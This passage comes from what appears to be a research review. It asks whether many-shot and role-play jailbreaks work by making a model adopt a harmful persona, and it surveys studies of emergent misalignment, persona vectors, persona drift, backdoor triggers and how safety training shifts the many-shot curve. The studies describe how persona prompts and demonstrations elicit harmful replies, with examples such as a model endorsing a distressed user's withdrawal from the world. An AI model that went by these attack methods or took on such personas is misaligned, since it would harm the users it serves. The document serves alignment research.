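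Some of the 64 questions concerned money or physical risk, so the researchers also analysed 35 that had nothing to do with money, danger, health or crime.

| Questions | Form of the bad answers | After financial advice | After sports advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | Demonstrations | 30.6% | 32.3% |
| All 64 | Document excerpts | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 35 unrelated | Demonstrations | 28.6% | 31.4% |
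| 35 unrelated | Document excerpts | 1.1% | 1.4% |

One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home, whereas after the excerpts it suggested learning some of the language and getting to know people. Human raters who didn't know which condition each reply came from found nearly the same rates as the scoring model.

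Copying can't explain this, because advice about loneliness has almost nothing in common with advice about investments. The presence of harmful text can't explain it either, since that was the same in both conditions. The simulator account explains the contrast well, because demonstrations are evidence about the speaker whose turn comes next, while excerpts are evidence about the people who wrote them.

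A further comparison, with one set of financial examples, kept the question-and-answer layout but varied how the examples were presented. Misalignment was 37.5% when they were presented as demonstrations, 0% when they were labelled as negative examples, and 0.8% when they were labelled as reports of other people's cases. A mechanism that only matched new questions to earlier question-answer pairs should have had some effect in all three conditions, so the model evidently takes account of what the examples are for.

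#### Who gave the advice

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that demonstrations are evidence about the assistant. Liu and colleagues put the bad answers into a genuine conversation history, either as the assistant's earlier turns or as results returned by a software tool. On 35 new questions chosen to bring out bad traits, Gemini had given misaligned replies 53% to 68% of the time when the demonstrations were written out in a single message. When the same kind of advice was in the assistant's earlier turns and the final message was neutral, the rate was 5% after financial advice and 1% after sports advice.

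An assistant's own turns had almost no effect, although they should be the best possible evidence about its character. The effect seems to depend on whether the context presents the behaviour as something to continue. The rates below are for cases where the final message explicitly asked the model to continue it.

| Model | Examples | In the assistant's turns | In the tool's results |
|---|---|---|---|
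| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance | 52% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sports | 46% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 35% | 1% |
| Grok 4.1 | Sports | 19% | 2% |

The speaker's identity made a large difference for xAI's Grok 4.1, as the persona account implies, but almost none for Gemini. The difference for Grok isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Ordinary instruction following can explain most of these figures, since an obedient model will misbehave when asked to continue bad advice. The same request produced no misaligned replies in a control with harmless text. The demonstrations without an explicit request are therefore better evidence about personas.

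Instructions could also remove the effect. In tests where attacks produced misaligned replies 40% to 56% of the time, Liu and colleagues added a system message that marked the material as untrusted evidence. The rate fell to 0 out of 105 replies for each of the four combinations of attack and subject. As with the warning to Claude 2.0, a short statement about how to treat the examples affected the replies more than the examples did.

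#### More examples, less misalignment

Gemini's misalignment did not rise with the number of examples, as it should have if the spread of bad advice and many-shot jailbreaking were the same process. The table includes a milder set of demonstrations that repeat common false beliefs.

| Demonstrations | Financial advice | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 3% |
| 4 | 40% | 16% |
| 8 | 40% | 14% |
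| 16 | 27% | 17% |
| 32 | 9% | 16% |
| 48 | 14% | 9% |
| 64 | 8% | 13% |

These figures come from one set of examples per subject, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt could have caused the decline. Refusals became more common in the longer prompts, which suggests the model had begun to treat them as attacks. A Bayesian explanation is also possible. Two reckless financial tips could come from a reckless person or from a source that only gives reckless financial tips, but 64 in a row make the narrow source more probable. In either case, many-shot compliance, which kept rising up to 205 shots in Claude 2.0, can't simply be a stronger version of the same effect.

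The effect also doesn't appear in every model. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies about 11% of the time after demonstrations of financial advice. Kimi K2.5 reached 6% after demonstrations of false beliefs and hardly changed after financial advice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect, but each condition had only 32 replies, so a true rate of up to about 10% remains possible. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent difference between demonstrations and documents, even with 128 examples. All these models began as predictors of text, so the simulator account needs a further assumption about their later training to explain why only some change character.

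### A reckless person or a rule about recklessness

Even in Gemini, the spread doesn't settle whether the model adopted a persona. A rule such as "recommend the most extreme course of action" would cover risky investments, dangerous sports and cutting off one's family. Evidence for a persona would be a trait that the examples don't show and the rule doesn't imply. Grok came close to showing one when, asked how society should treat criminals, it proposed executing all of them immediately, however minor the crime. The proposal is cruel as well as reckless, but it is also extreme, so the rule could explain it. Liu and colleagues give each reply a single alignment score, which doesn't separate recklessness from malice or dishonesty. Scoring these traits separately would show whether they appear in the combinations found in people.

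Another approach is to measure how misbehaviour changes with distance from the examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared three ways of making the same four models misbehave: training on insecure code, a system message telling the model to be evil, and eight demonstrations of evil answers. They gave the models 2,000 questions that people had asked chatbots. For each question, they rated how evil the reply was on a scale from 0 to 100, and measured how far the original model's internal representation of the question was from its representation of the insecure-code data.

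| Method | Average correlation between distance and evil | Average evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Training on insecure code | −0.75 | 28 |
| Evil system message | −0.08 | 50 |
| Eight demonstrations | +0.43 | 17 |

Misbehaviour from training faded with distance from the training data, which Li and colleagues regard as evidence against a switch to a generally evil persona. Misbehaviour from demonstrations did not fade in this way, but this doesn't establish that demonstrations evoke a persona, because the distances were measured from the insecure code and the demonstrations answered eight broad questions unrelated to code. Questions far from the code may be close to those eight, in which case a positive correlation between misbehaviour and distance from the code would mean that the effect fades with distance from the demonstrations. Measuring distances from the demonstrations instead would show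 whether it does.

If models generalize differently from bad examples in a prompt than from bad examples in training, much of the evidence for personas is less relevant to jailbreaks, because it comes from studies of training. For example, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) could both cause and reverse misalignment by adjusting single internal features linked to personas.

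### What stated reasoning can show

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. After eight reckless answers, a model might write that it should respond as a reckless adviser. How strongly this supports the persona account depends on how likely the model would be to write the same words if the account were false. The reasoning, like the reply, is a continuation of the context. A model that had learned only a rule of giving extreme advice might still describe that rule as a character, because people usually describe behaviour that way.

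The words might also have no influence on the answer. Researchers could check by replacing the reasoning with a neutral version and letting the model continue. If the advice stayed reckless, the stated persona didn't cause it. If the advice became sensible, the immediate cause was a character description the model had written into its own context, and researchers would still have to explain how the demonstrations led the model to write it.

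*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) cites a finding that models' assessments of themselves follow how misaligned further training has made them, but it also describes such self-assessment as unreliable and dependent on context. It adds that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent a persona produced by training will be, or whether the persona fully explains the model's behaviour. If a model says it is playing a reckless adviser, that therefore doesn't establish whether it will also lie or be cruel when a question allows it.

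Demonstrations can also work without stated reasoning. In the personality tests by Anil and colleagues, the models took on the demonstrated traits while giving one-word answers.

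## Characters set up by description and role-play

A description or a role-play can introduce a persona without any examples of the behaviour that safety training suppresses. This is a purer test of the simulator account than a many-shot prompt, because the context contains no harmful replies to copy. If a description alone makes harmful replies more likely, the model itself has to supply what such a character would say.

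The test is still flawed because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and a request to speak as someone else is an instruction. A model might follow it as it would a request for a limerick, without changing which persona is speaking.

In 2023, Deshpande et al. and Shah et al. each used system messages to assign personas to chatbots. Su, Zhou et al. (2026) cite both studies in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* as evidence that an assigned persona can substantially change how safely a model behaves. Researchers can't tell from replies alone whether the speaker changed or the model merely followed instructions, so later researchers took measurements inside the network.

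### Finding a trait inside a model

At each token, a network's internal state is a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), which defines a point in a space with that many dimensions. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues found directions in this space for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and called them persona vectors. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues adapted Chen et al.'s method to base models in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026).

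The model answers the same questions under two kinds of prompt, one calling for the trait and the other for its opposite. A second language model scores the answers, and the researchers discard any that are incoherent or don't show what the prompt called for. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average internal states for the two sets, and steering the model with it should strengthen the trait.

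Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for traits such as evil and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an openly available model. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, although humour developed much later than evil. Vectors from these early stages also worked on the finished chat model, which supports the view that safety training selects among traits the base model already has. But the evil vector is made by subtracting harmless answers from evil ones, so it also includes any other differences between them, possibly including a tendency to refuse.

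Researchers testing whether a persona causes a reply should measure the persona before the reply begins, because writing something malicious could itself produce a malicious-looking internal state. *Neural Transparency* (2025) measures it at the last token of the system message. A language model wrote 25 system messages for each of eight traits, five at each of five levels of strength, and Llama 3.2 3B processed them. The intended level accounted for between 34% and 90% of the variation in the position of Llama's internal state along the trait's direction. The percentage was lowest for hallucination and above 70% for the top five traits, which included toxicity.

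These figures compare the internal state with what the system message asked for, not with what the model then wrote. They are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the layer of the network that gave the best fit. They show that the model registers a described character before it replies, which a model that only follows instructions would also have to do.

### The default persona among 275 others

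In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the default assistant with 275 other roles, including consultant, pirate, ghost and hive. For each role, they combined five system messages with 240 questions to get 1,200 replies, kept the replies that expressed the role, and averaged the model's internal states across them. They did this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

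Lu and colleagues then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models it ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to reviewers, analysts and consultants at the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the way in from the professional end, while on the next nine directions it was well inside the range. They define the assistant axis as the difference between the default assistant's average state and the average over all fully expressed roles. This axis closely matches the first direction, which they had found without using the assistant.

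The result depends partly on the list of roles, which the researchers developed with a language model. A list with many mythical beings will produce an axis from the fantastical to the sober. The space of roles accounts for only 19% to 34% of the variation in internal states across ordinary assistant replies. Much of the rest probably reflects the subject and wording of the reply.

Moving a model along the axis changed how completely it took on a role. Qwen was asked where it came from while it was playing an economist, and it replied that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. So a role-play prompt seems able either to replace the assistant or to leave it playing a part, with a gradual transition between the two.

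### Conversations that cause drift

A model can also leave its default persona without being asked to play a role, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had three other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. Conversations about coding and writing kept the models near the assistant end, while emotional and philosophical ones moved them steadily away, whichever model played the user.

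Some of the resulting behaviour was harmful. In one conversation, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind and failed to recognise an emergency. When the researchers replayed the user's messages and kept Llama's internal state from falling below a threshold on the assistant axis, Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. Instruction following poorly explains the original reply, because the user hadn't assigned Llama a character. However, the users were simulated, and none of the three models used written reasoning or was among the most capable available.

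The way models drift fits badly with the simplest Bayesian mixture, in which each message adds to the accumulated evidence, so its content should predict how far the persona moves. Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Part of this may be an artefact, since the latest message in a conversation about grief is a good guide to the earlier ones. Position on the axis also needn't be proportional to log odds.

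Drift away from the assistant character can also reverse. A role-play prompt cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical requests in character. Ordinary how-to questions then brought it back towards the assistant character, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

Models can drift from the assistant persona even while coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied long coding sessions with 23 models from 10 organisations and found substantial drift in some models, mainly in tone and in how they presented themselves. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary did not reliably remove the drift, but a single reminder of the assistant persona largely restored the usual manner. On one test of keeping to formatting rules, a reminder with the same structure but no persona worked just as well.

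Assigned personas also fade. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a model played the human user in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages, and its internal state moved away from the user role as they went on. *PsyPlay* (2025) reports that when GPT-3.5 played characters with negative personalities, they became less recognisable in longer dialogues, while positive ones became more recognisable. In a simple mixture, every line a character speaks is further evidence for that character, so an assigned persona should strengthen over time. Fading suggests either that safety training keeps pulling the model back or that the model gives the original description less weight as more text follows. Earlier work cited by Lu and colleagues favours the second explanation and calls it attention decay.

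### Distance from the assistant and harmful replies

Lu and colleagues also tested jailbreaks that assign the model a persona likely to comply. They used 1,100 combinations of persona and question from a collection by Shah and colleagues that covers 44 kinds of harm. The three models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these, compared with between 0.5% and 4.5% when the persona was removed. The prompts contained no demonstrations, so copying can't explain the difference, but obedience to the prompt still could.

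A second experiment put the role and the harmful request in separate turns. In the first turn, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation between first turns in how often the second reply was harmful.

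An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. If leaving the default persona only switched off a safeguard, both should have been about equally harmful. The kind of character the model plays evidently matters, as the simulator account predicts. But a model that obeys an instruction to act like a demon would produce the same difference.

*Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models' role-play became steadily less faithful as characters became less moral. Models had the most trouble portraying deceit and manipulation, which they often replaced with crude aggression. Models with strong safety training did particularly badly. This counts against the strict claim that safety training leaves the other personas intact. It doesn't conflict with the high jailbreak rates, because a model can still give harmful answers while playing a villain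 badly.

### Training a character into the model

Su and colleagues propose that a single cause, which they call character, explains emergent misalignment after fine-tuning, backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger activates) and susceptibility to persona jailbreaks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance. GPT-5 had written the answers in one of three characters: evil, sycophantic or hallucinating (confidently making things up). For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the models on incorrect advice with no particular character.

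The evil character produced much more misalignment than the incorrect advice, which produced almost none. The character also barely changed scores on a general knowledge test, so a loss of ability doesn't explain the bad behaviour.

The team then gave the models 100 harmful requests framed to suit each character and counted a reply as a success only if it provided usable help.

| Model | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
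|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, before fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, after | 81% | 45% | 81% |

To create the backdoor, each model was trained on 500 in-character examples that contained a trigger and 500 normal examples that did not. The same kind of harmful request succeeded 44% to 95% of the time with the trigger, while the models refused 92% to 97% of harmful requests without it.

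The contrast between the rows shows that training made the models susceptible to these prompts. It is weaker evidence about ordinary jailbreaks, because the same prompts almost never worked on the original models. Those models presumably already had some representation of an evil character, but a prompt that suited the character was rarely enough to elicit it.

The last column is also hard for the theory to explain. The hallucinating models provided usable harmful help about as often as the evil ones, although a character who makes things up should give confident nonsense. Fine-tuning on thousands of answers without refusals may simply have made the models less likely to refuse, so that the framing of the request was enough to elicit harmful help.

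Su and colleagues measured Qwen's internal activity along a direction associated with an evil character, and found much more of it in successful jailbreaks than in failed direct requests. But the two groups differed in both the prompt and the outcome. The team also averaged the activity over the reply, so an evil reply could raise the measurement whatever led the model to write it. They describe this evidence as correlational.

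### A changed speaker or a suppressed refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing one direction from a chat model's internal states largely disables refusal, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), however, finds distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Either way, role-play might work simply by suppressing one or more of these directions. Movement along a persona direction would then be a side effect, or the same change described differently.

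The two directions can be compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a cosine of −0.18 between a "compliant" persona and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, and −0.28 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The persona direction is therefore not the refusal direction reversed. Zhong and Li also rule out direct cancellation, but that conclusion is too strong. They added the persona vector at three times a reference length, so even a cosine of −0.18 removes about half the reference length along the refusal direction.

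Their interventions are more informative. They added the persona vector at layer 20 of Llama's 32, gave the model 313 harmful requests, and then tried several ways to restore refusal.

| Change to Llama 3.1 8B | Refused | Complied | Incoherent or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
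| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

Removing the persona direction at the layer where the researchers had just added it mostly undoes the change, so the 96.8% result is unsurprising. Removing it at layer 22 is a better test, because two more layers have processed the altered state by then. Most refusals still came back, which suggests that the persona vector acts mainly on later layers, where the model turns an existing signal into a refusal.

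This favours two interacting mechanisms over one. But the researchers changed the network's state directly instead of using a role-play prompt, and more than half of the altered model's replies were incoherent or only partly harmful. "Compliant" is also an unusual character. The vector came from prompts contrasting compliance with its opposite, and a general tendency to follow instructions would produce much the same vector.

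*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests an actual role-play attack on non-transformer language models. The role-play added a persona component that partly opposed the refusal direction (cosine −0.30). Strengthening refusal alone reduced the attack's success rate to 38.0%, and also removing the persona component reduced it to 17.5%, but removing the component alone left it at 79.5%. If role-play worked only by changing the speaker, removing the component alone should have restored the assistant and its refusals. The result may not carry over to transformers, because the two directions were aligned in the ones tested.

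*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) divided role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and task instructions, using professionals rather than villains as the roles. Across four models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to the combined scenario and instructions raised it by only 12.4.

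These figures support the instruction-following explanation, but less strongly than they seem to. The persona was added last, when compliance was already high and had less room to rise. A scenario is also evidence about who is speaking, so under the simulator account, the persona's influence can come partly from the scenario as well as from the sentences that name a role.

Chowdhury and colleagues also compared the model's internal states for harmful requests with those for harmless versions on the same topics. When role-play overturned a refusal, about 75% to 80% of the usual difference remained at the request, but only 9% to 14% remained at the markers that open the assistant's turn. When the model still refused, 26% to 30% remained at those markers. So even when role-play worked, the model's internal states at the request evidently still distinguished it from a harmless one. This agrees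 with *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), which found no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak weakens the harmfulness signal and how well it works.

This pattern would appear if the model recognised harm but predicted a speaker who would help anyway, or if its instructions suppressed refusal without changing the speaker. Restoring the missing difference brought refusal back, in some settings for every request, but this doesn't separate the two explanations because it would work whatever had weakened the signal. The researchers also tested those corrections on the same requests they had derived them from. Later edits aimed at the scenario raised Gemma's refusal rate on harmless requests by 87 percentage points.

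Better evidence comes from behaviour that refusal can't explain. When Lu and colleagues steered models towards the assistant during persona jailbreaks, harmful replies fell sharply, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. The models usually still answered, but with harmless advice. For example, when asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, Llama in the role of an extremist suggested vandalism without steering and boycotts with it. If steering had only restored a refusal signal, the models should have refused instead. The drift in emotional conversations is also hard to explain by refusal, because a lonely user's messages don't call for one.

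#### Facts about a life

In part of *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) avoided both refusal and explicit instructions by giving Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 question-and-answer pairs in which an unnamed historical figure gives facts about their life. The model increasingly answered new questions as that person.

The effect extended to beliefs absent from the examples. The team used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal state whether it represents a statement as true. They compared false statements that the person would have believed, such as that a substance called the ether carries light, with false statements that the person would have rejected. The probe scored the first kind as less false. Unrelated facts, or facts shuffled between several people, did not produce this difference. A rule for answering biographical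 questions has no obvious connection to nineteenth-century physics, so this is good evidence that the model infers a person from the context. The experiment tested only harmless views, so it is not evidence about refusal.

Role-play through prompts or in-context facts changed the model's internal representation of truth only a little, while emergent misalignment changed it much more. The small change under role-play fits the simulator account's distinction between what a model knows and what its character says. But the contrast with emergent misalignment also means that a persona set up by a prompt can differ internally from one created by harmful training, even when they sound alike. This weakens the case for the single cause that Su and colleagues propose.

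### Whether role-play has a curve of its own

None of these studies plots harmful replies against the amount of description or role-play in a prompt, and no such plot has turned up elsewhere to compare with the many-shot curve. Sturgeon and colleagues vary the amount of description, from 0 to 32 facts, but they measure how fully the model adopts a historical identity. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) varies the detail of a persona's profile and measures how realistic the simulated personalities are. Lu and colleagues plot harmful replies, but against the strength of steering rather than the amount of text.

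The missing curve, of NLL against the number of sentences of description, would be useful because the prompts would contain no demonstrations from which to learn a task. In the two-persona mixture, suppose the log odds against a compliant persona start at 8, and each sentence of description makes that persona 20 times more likely relative to the refusing one. The NLL of a compliant reply would fall from 8 to 5.0 after one sentence, 2.1 after two and 0.3 after three. With real descriptions it would probably fall more slowly, since calling a character "cruel" adds little after calling them "heartless".

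Researchers could test whether a description changes only a persona's prior by placing the same description before varying numbers of demonstrations. If it does, fewer demonstrations should be needed, but each should provide the same evidence as before. Bigelow and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined steering with demonstrations. An instruction to comply could have the same effect, so the experiment would also need a description that implies a willing character without telling the model to play one.

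## What safety training does to the curve

Safety training makes a chat model refuse a harmful request that comes with no demonstrations, so it must raise the left-hand end of the many-shot curve. If it works only by lowering the prior of the compliant personas, enough demonstrations should still make those personas likely again, and each demonstration should have as much effect as before. Anil and colleagues found roughly this pattern in Claude models. Training raised the intercept and left the exponent roughly unchanged. A later study of a smaller model brought the exponent close to zero on most of its tests.

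### Ordinary training and training against the attack

Anil and colleagues measured the curve at several points during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They used insulting replies for both kinds of training, and harmful replies about deception for reinforcement learning. As training went on, the intercept rose, but further demonstrations kept lowering the negative log-likelihood (NLL). (One caption in the study has the intercept falling. The main text has it rising, as it must if the behaviour becomes less likely.)

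Reinforcement learning could also produce the same result by making the model overconfident, so that every wording except the most likely one gets a higher NLL, including insults that another model wrote. Raising the temperature, which spreads probability more evenly over the possible tokens, should undo this. The team recalculated Claude 2.0's insult curve at six temperatures. The best of them lowered the intercept only a little compared with the rise during reinforcement learning, so overconfidence is not the main cause. Reinforcement learning may still have changed which wordings are most likely, since no temperature would reverse that.

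The team then trained models specifically to resist many-shot prompts. The supervised version used prompts with one to ten demonstrations, mixing harmless and harmful questions with harmless and harmful answers. The target reply was always harmless. When they tested the trained model with up to 30 demonstrations, the intercept had risen again, but the exponent for harmful replies had hardly changed.

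Enough of the same training did flatten the curve for harmless replies, so that demonstrations of good answers no longer made a good answer more likely. Bayes' rule would produce this asymmetry, because one more good reply changes little when nearly all the probability is already on a well-behaved assistant, while a bad reply is still strong evidence against that assistant. But good examples would also make no difference to a model without personas if it already answered well.

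For the reinforcement learning version, the team took a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual safety prompts with many-shot prompts of up to ten demonstrations. The model was still susceptible to the attack, so it produced some harmful replies and received low scores for them. The outcome was the same as with supervised training, and devoting up to half of the training prompts to such attacks made no qualitative difference. The floor K did not change significantly in any of these experiments.

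Thirty shots is only three times the longest prompt in the targeted training, and the harmful replies in the supervised test had NLLs of roughly 250 to 310 nats. A modest change in the exponent would be hard to see over such narrow ranges. The experiments are better evidence that training did not stop the curve from falling than that it left the exponent unchanged.

In the invented example with α = 0.5 and K = 0, the NLL reaches 1 nat at C² shots, so doubling C quadruples the number of shots needed. Whether that is enough depends on the context window. Harmful demonstrations in the original experiments averaged about 340 tokens, so a window of 4,000 tokens holds about 12 of them and a window of a million tokens about 2,900. With C = 8, the NLL reaches 1 nat at 64 shots, which fit easily in the long window but not in the short one. To keep the NLL above 1 nat up to the end of the long window,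 the developer would have to raise C to about 54. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept may protect a model with a limited window, but they doubt it is a long-term solution and would prefer a lower exponent or a higher floor.

### Why a lower prior would raise the intercept

On the simulator account, safety training teaches the model which character the assistant usually is. It should do little to change how the model predicts a compliant character would talk. Each demonstration of compliance should therefore count as strongly in favour of that character as it did before training, though the character starts out less likely.

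Reinforcement learning provides a mathematical version of this argument. Suppose the developer wants the highest average reward r, minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the original model p_old. The best choice is the reweighted model of Korbak and Perez,

p_new = p_old·exp(r/λ)/Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Let p be any candidate for the trained model. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r = λ·(log p_new − log p_old + log Z). Putting this into the developer's objective gives

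average reward − λ·KL(p, p_old) = λ·log Z − λ·KL(p, p_new).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same, so the best possible candidate is p_new itself.

The formula applies to each context separately. With the reward and penalty from the earlier example, the log odds of a harmful answer fall by 10, whether the context contains no demonstrations or two hundred. A lower prior for a compliant persona also subtracts a constant from the log odds, without changing the contribution of each demonstration.

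Actual training can depart from this ideal because developers can reward replies only in the contexts they have collected, and the network has to generalise to the rest. If the effect of training weakened in longer prompts, the trained model's curve would start higher and then rejoin the curve from before training, which would look like a larger exponent. The limited-reach explanation gives some reason to expect this, but the targeted training showed no clear sign of it up to 30 shots.

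Reweighting replies can also change a persona as well as its prior. A gruff mechanic, for example, might give sound advice but insult the customers. A reward that penalises insults makes the rude replies rarer and leaves the advice alone, so the mechanic becomes politer. The formula reduces to a change of prior only if all of a persona's replies earn about the same reward.

General in-context learning is also consistent with the main result. Training could make the model more inclined to refuse without affecting its ability to learn from examples, and the model would then learn to comply as fast as before. An unchanged exponent therefore does little to show whether the model is adopting a persona or learning a task.

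### Adding to the NLL or multiplying it

The fits don't quite match the argument from priors. Lowering a behaviour's prior adds a roughly constant number of nats to the NLL as long as the behaviour is still unlikely, whereas raising C in the power law multiplies the NLL. No published study seems to have examined this difference, so the comparison below is calculated from the formulas rather than measured.

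If the NLL of a one-word bad answer to a single question follows the curve 8·n^(−0.5), lowering the odds of that answer by a factor of 7.4 (2 nats) raises the NLL at one shot from 8 to 10. Raising C by a quarter has the same effect at one shot. At 256 shots, the lower prior raises the NLL from 0.5 to 1.8, but the higher C raises it only to 0.6. The average slope between those points on logarithmic axes is −0.31 with the lower prior, compared with −0.5 for the original curve. A change in the prior alone can therefore look like a fall in the exponent, but Anil and colleagues did not find such a fall.

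However, they ran their training experiments on long replies, and most of a long reply's NLL comes from its exact wording. Their plots for insults during reinforcement learning range from roughly 100 to 160 nats. The next table uses an invented curve in that range and assumes that training raises it by 25 nats at one shot.

| Case | 1 shot | 32 shots | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 130 | 109 | 0.05 |
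| C multiplied by 1.19 | 155 | 130 | 0.05 |
| 25 nats added throughout | 155 | 134 | 0.04 |
| Lower prior, rude persona dominant by 32 shots | 155 | 110 | 0.10 |

In the last case, the added nats disappear because the model has become almost certain to be rude. Its initial probability of being rude then no longer matters, and only the wording is left to predict.

Multiplication and the addition of a constant can't be distinguished in the published data. They differ by only four nats at 32 shots, and the study plots its curves without error bars and gives no table of values. A doubled exponent should be easier to notice. A pure change of prior would also most naturally double the exponent for insults, since Claude 2.0 was already insulting users more than half the time at around eight shots. For ordinary training, though, the team reports only that the exponent did not decrease, so it could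 have increased.

If the insult curves do stay parallel up to 32 shots, a lower prior can't be the main reason they rose. Training must then have changed how the model would word an insult, and perhaps its wording in general. Targeted reinforcement learning also raised the NLL of harmless replies, which gives some support for a general change. Anil and colleagues suggest that the trained model had moved away from the style of the evaluation replies. The same shift could explain part of the higher intercept on harmful replies, and that part would have little to do with safety.

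Repeating the training experiments on the yes/no personality questions would be a cleaner test, because wording hardly matters there. If each question has its own power-law curve, a lower prior should flatten it, as in the one-word example. If the power law comes from averaging over questions on which demonstrations have different effects, the exponent should stay about the same. In the earlier averaging example, raising the initial log odds against compliance from 8 to 10 would multiply the average NLL by 1.25 with no demonstrations and by about 1.4 with very many. An unchanged exponent on one-word answers would therefore favour a particular kind of mixture, which the results on long replies cannot do.

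### Priors, knowledge and evidence per shot

Arora and colleagues tried to separate the prior from the rest of the curve by fitting their Bayesian law before and after training. They further trained their small models of five random processes on data from just one, which stood for the desired behaviour. They then tried to bring back the other four with examples in the context.

A small amount of supervised fine-tuning mainly changed the fitted prior, which shifted abruptly to the favoured process once training passed a threshold. The model's knowledge of the other processes was still largely intact at that point, in that it gave their symbols much the same probabilities as before once it had recognised the process. More training eroded that knowledge too, and with enough fine-tuning, examples could no longer fully restore the suppressed behaviour.

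This order of events may not hold for large models. The biggest model tested had only 114 million weights. Across the sizes tested, the prior changed much more slowly in larger models, while knowledge began to change after about the same amount of training as in smaller ones. If this trend continued, the prior's head start over knowledge would shrink as models grew.

The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. DPO damaged the model's knowledge of all five processes, including the one it was supposed to favour. Its objective depends on the relative probability of the two replies, so training can succeed by making both less likely. For example, if both replies start at 10% and training lowers the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.01%, the preferred reply becomes 500 times as likely as the rejected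 one, but the model produces it half as often as before.

DPO is derived from the same penalised objective as the reweighting formula, so in theory its end point is pure reweighting. But in these experiments it changed more of what the model knew than supervised fine-tuning did, which is a good reason not to infer from the formula that real safety training leaves the other personas intact. The Bayesian law also fitted worse after training. Its average error rose from 2.8% to 7.0% with supervised fine-tuning and 8.5% with DPO. The fitted priors are therefore less reliable for the trained models, which are the ones whose priors are of interest.

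Arora and colleagues compared a real model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with its base model. The fitted priors for harmful answers and for three undesirable personality traits were lower in the Instruct model, but with enough demonstrations the weight on those behaviours rose to saturation in both models. They conclude that training changed the model's prior over tasks but not its knowledge of them. The simulator account makes the same claim about safety training, but for personas rather than tasks. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the conclusion depends on a formula that fitted real models no better than several non-Bayesian ones.

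Wolf and colleagues found a different result for β, the amount of evidence in each sentence. They fine-tuned a copy of a model to express an undesirable attitude, then gave the original model text from the copy and measured how quickly the original's predictions approached the copy's. For the base version of Llama 2 13B, β was about 1 to 2 nats per sentence. For the chat version, it was about five times larger for both disagreeableness and hostility to immigration.

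The base model began giving bad replies after a single sentence, and their number rose smoothly. The chat model gave only good replies after one sentence, then switched to bad ones within a few more. This pattern is consistent with training having made the bad persona rarer (a lower prior) and easier to distinguish from the assistant (a larger β).

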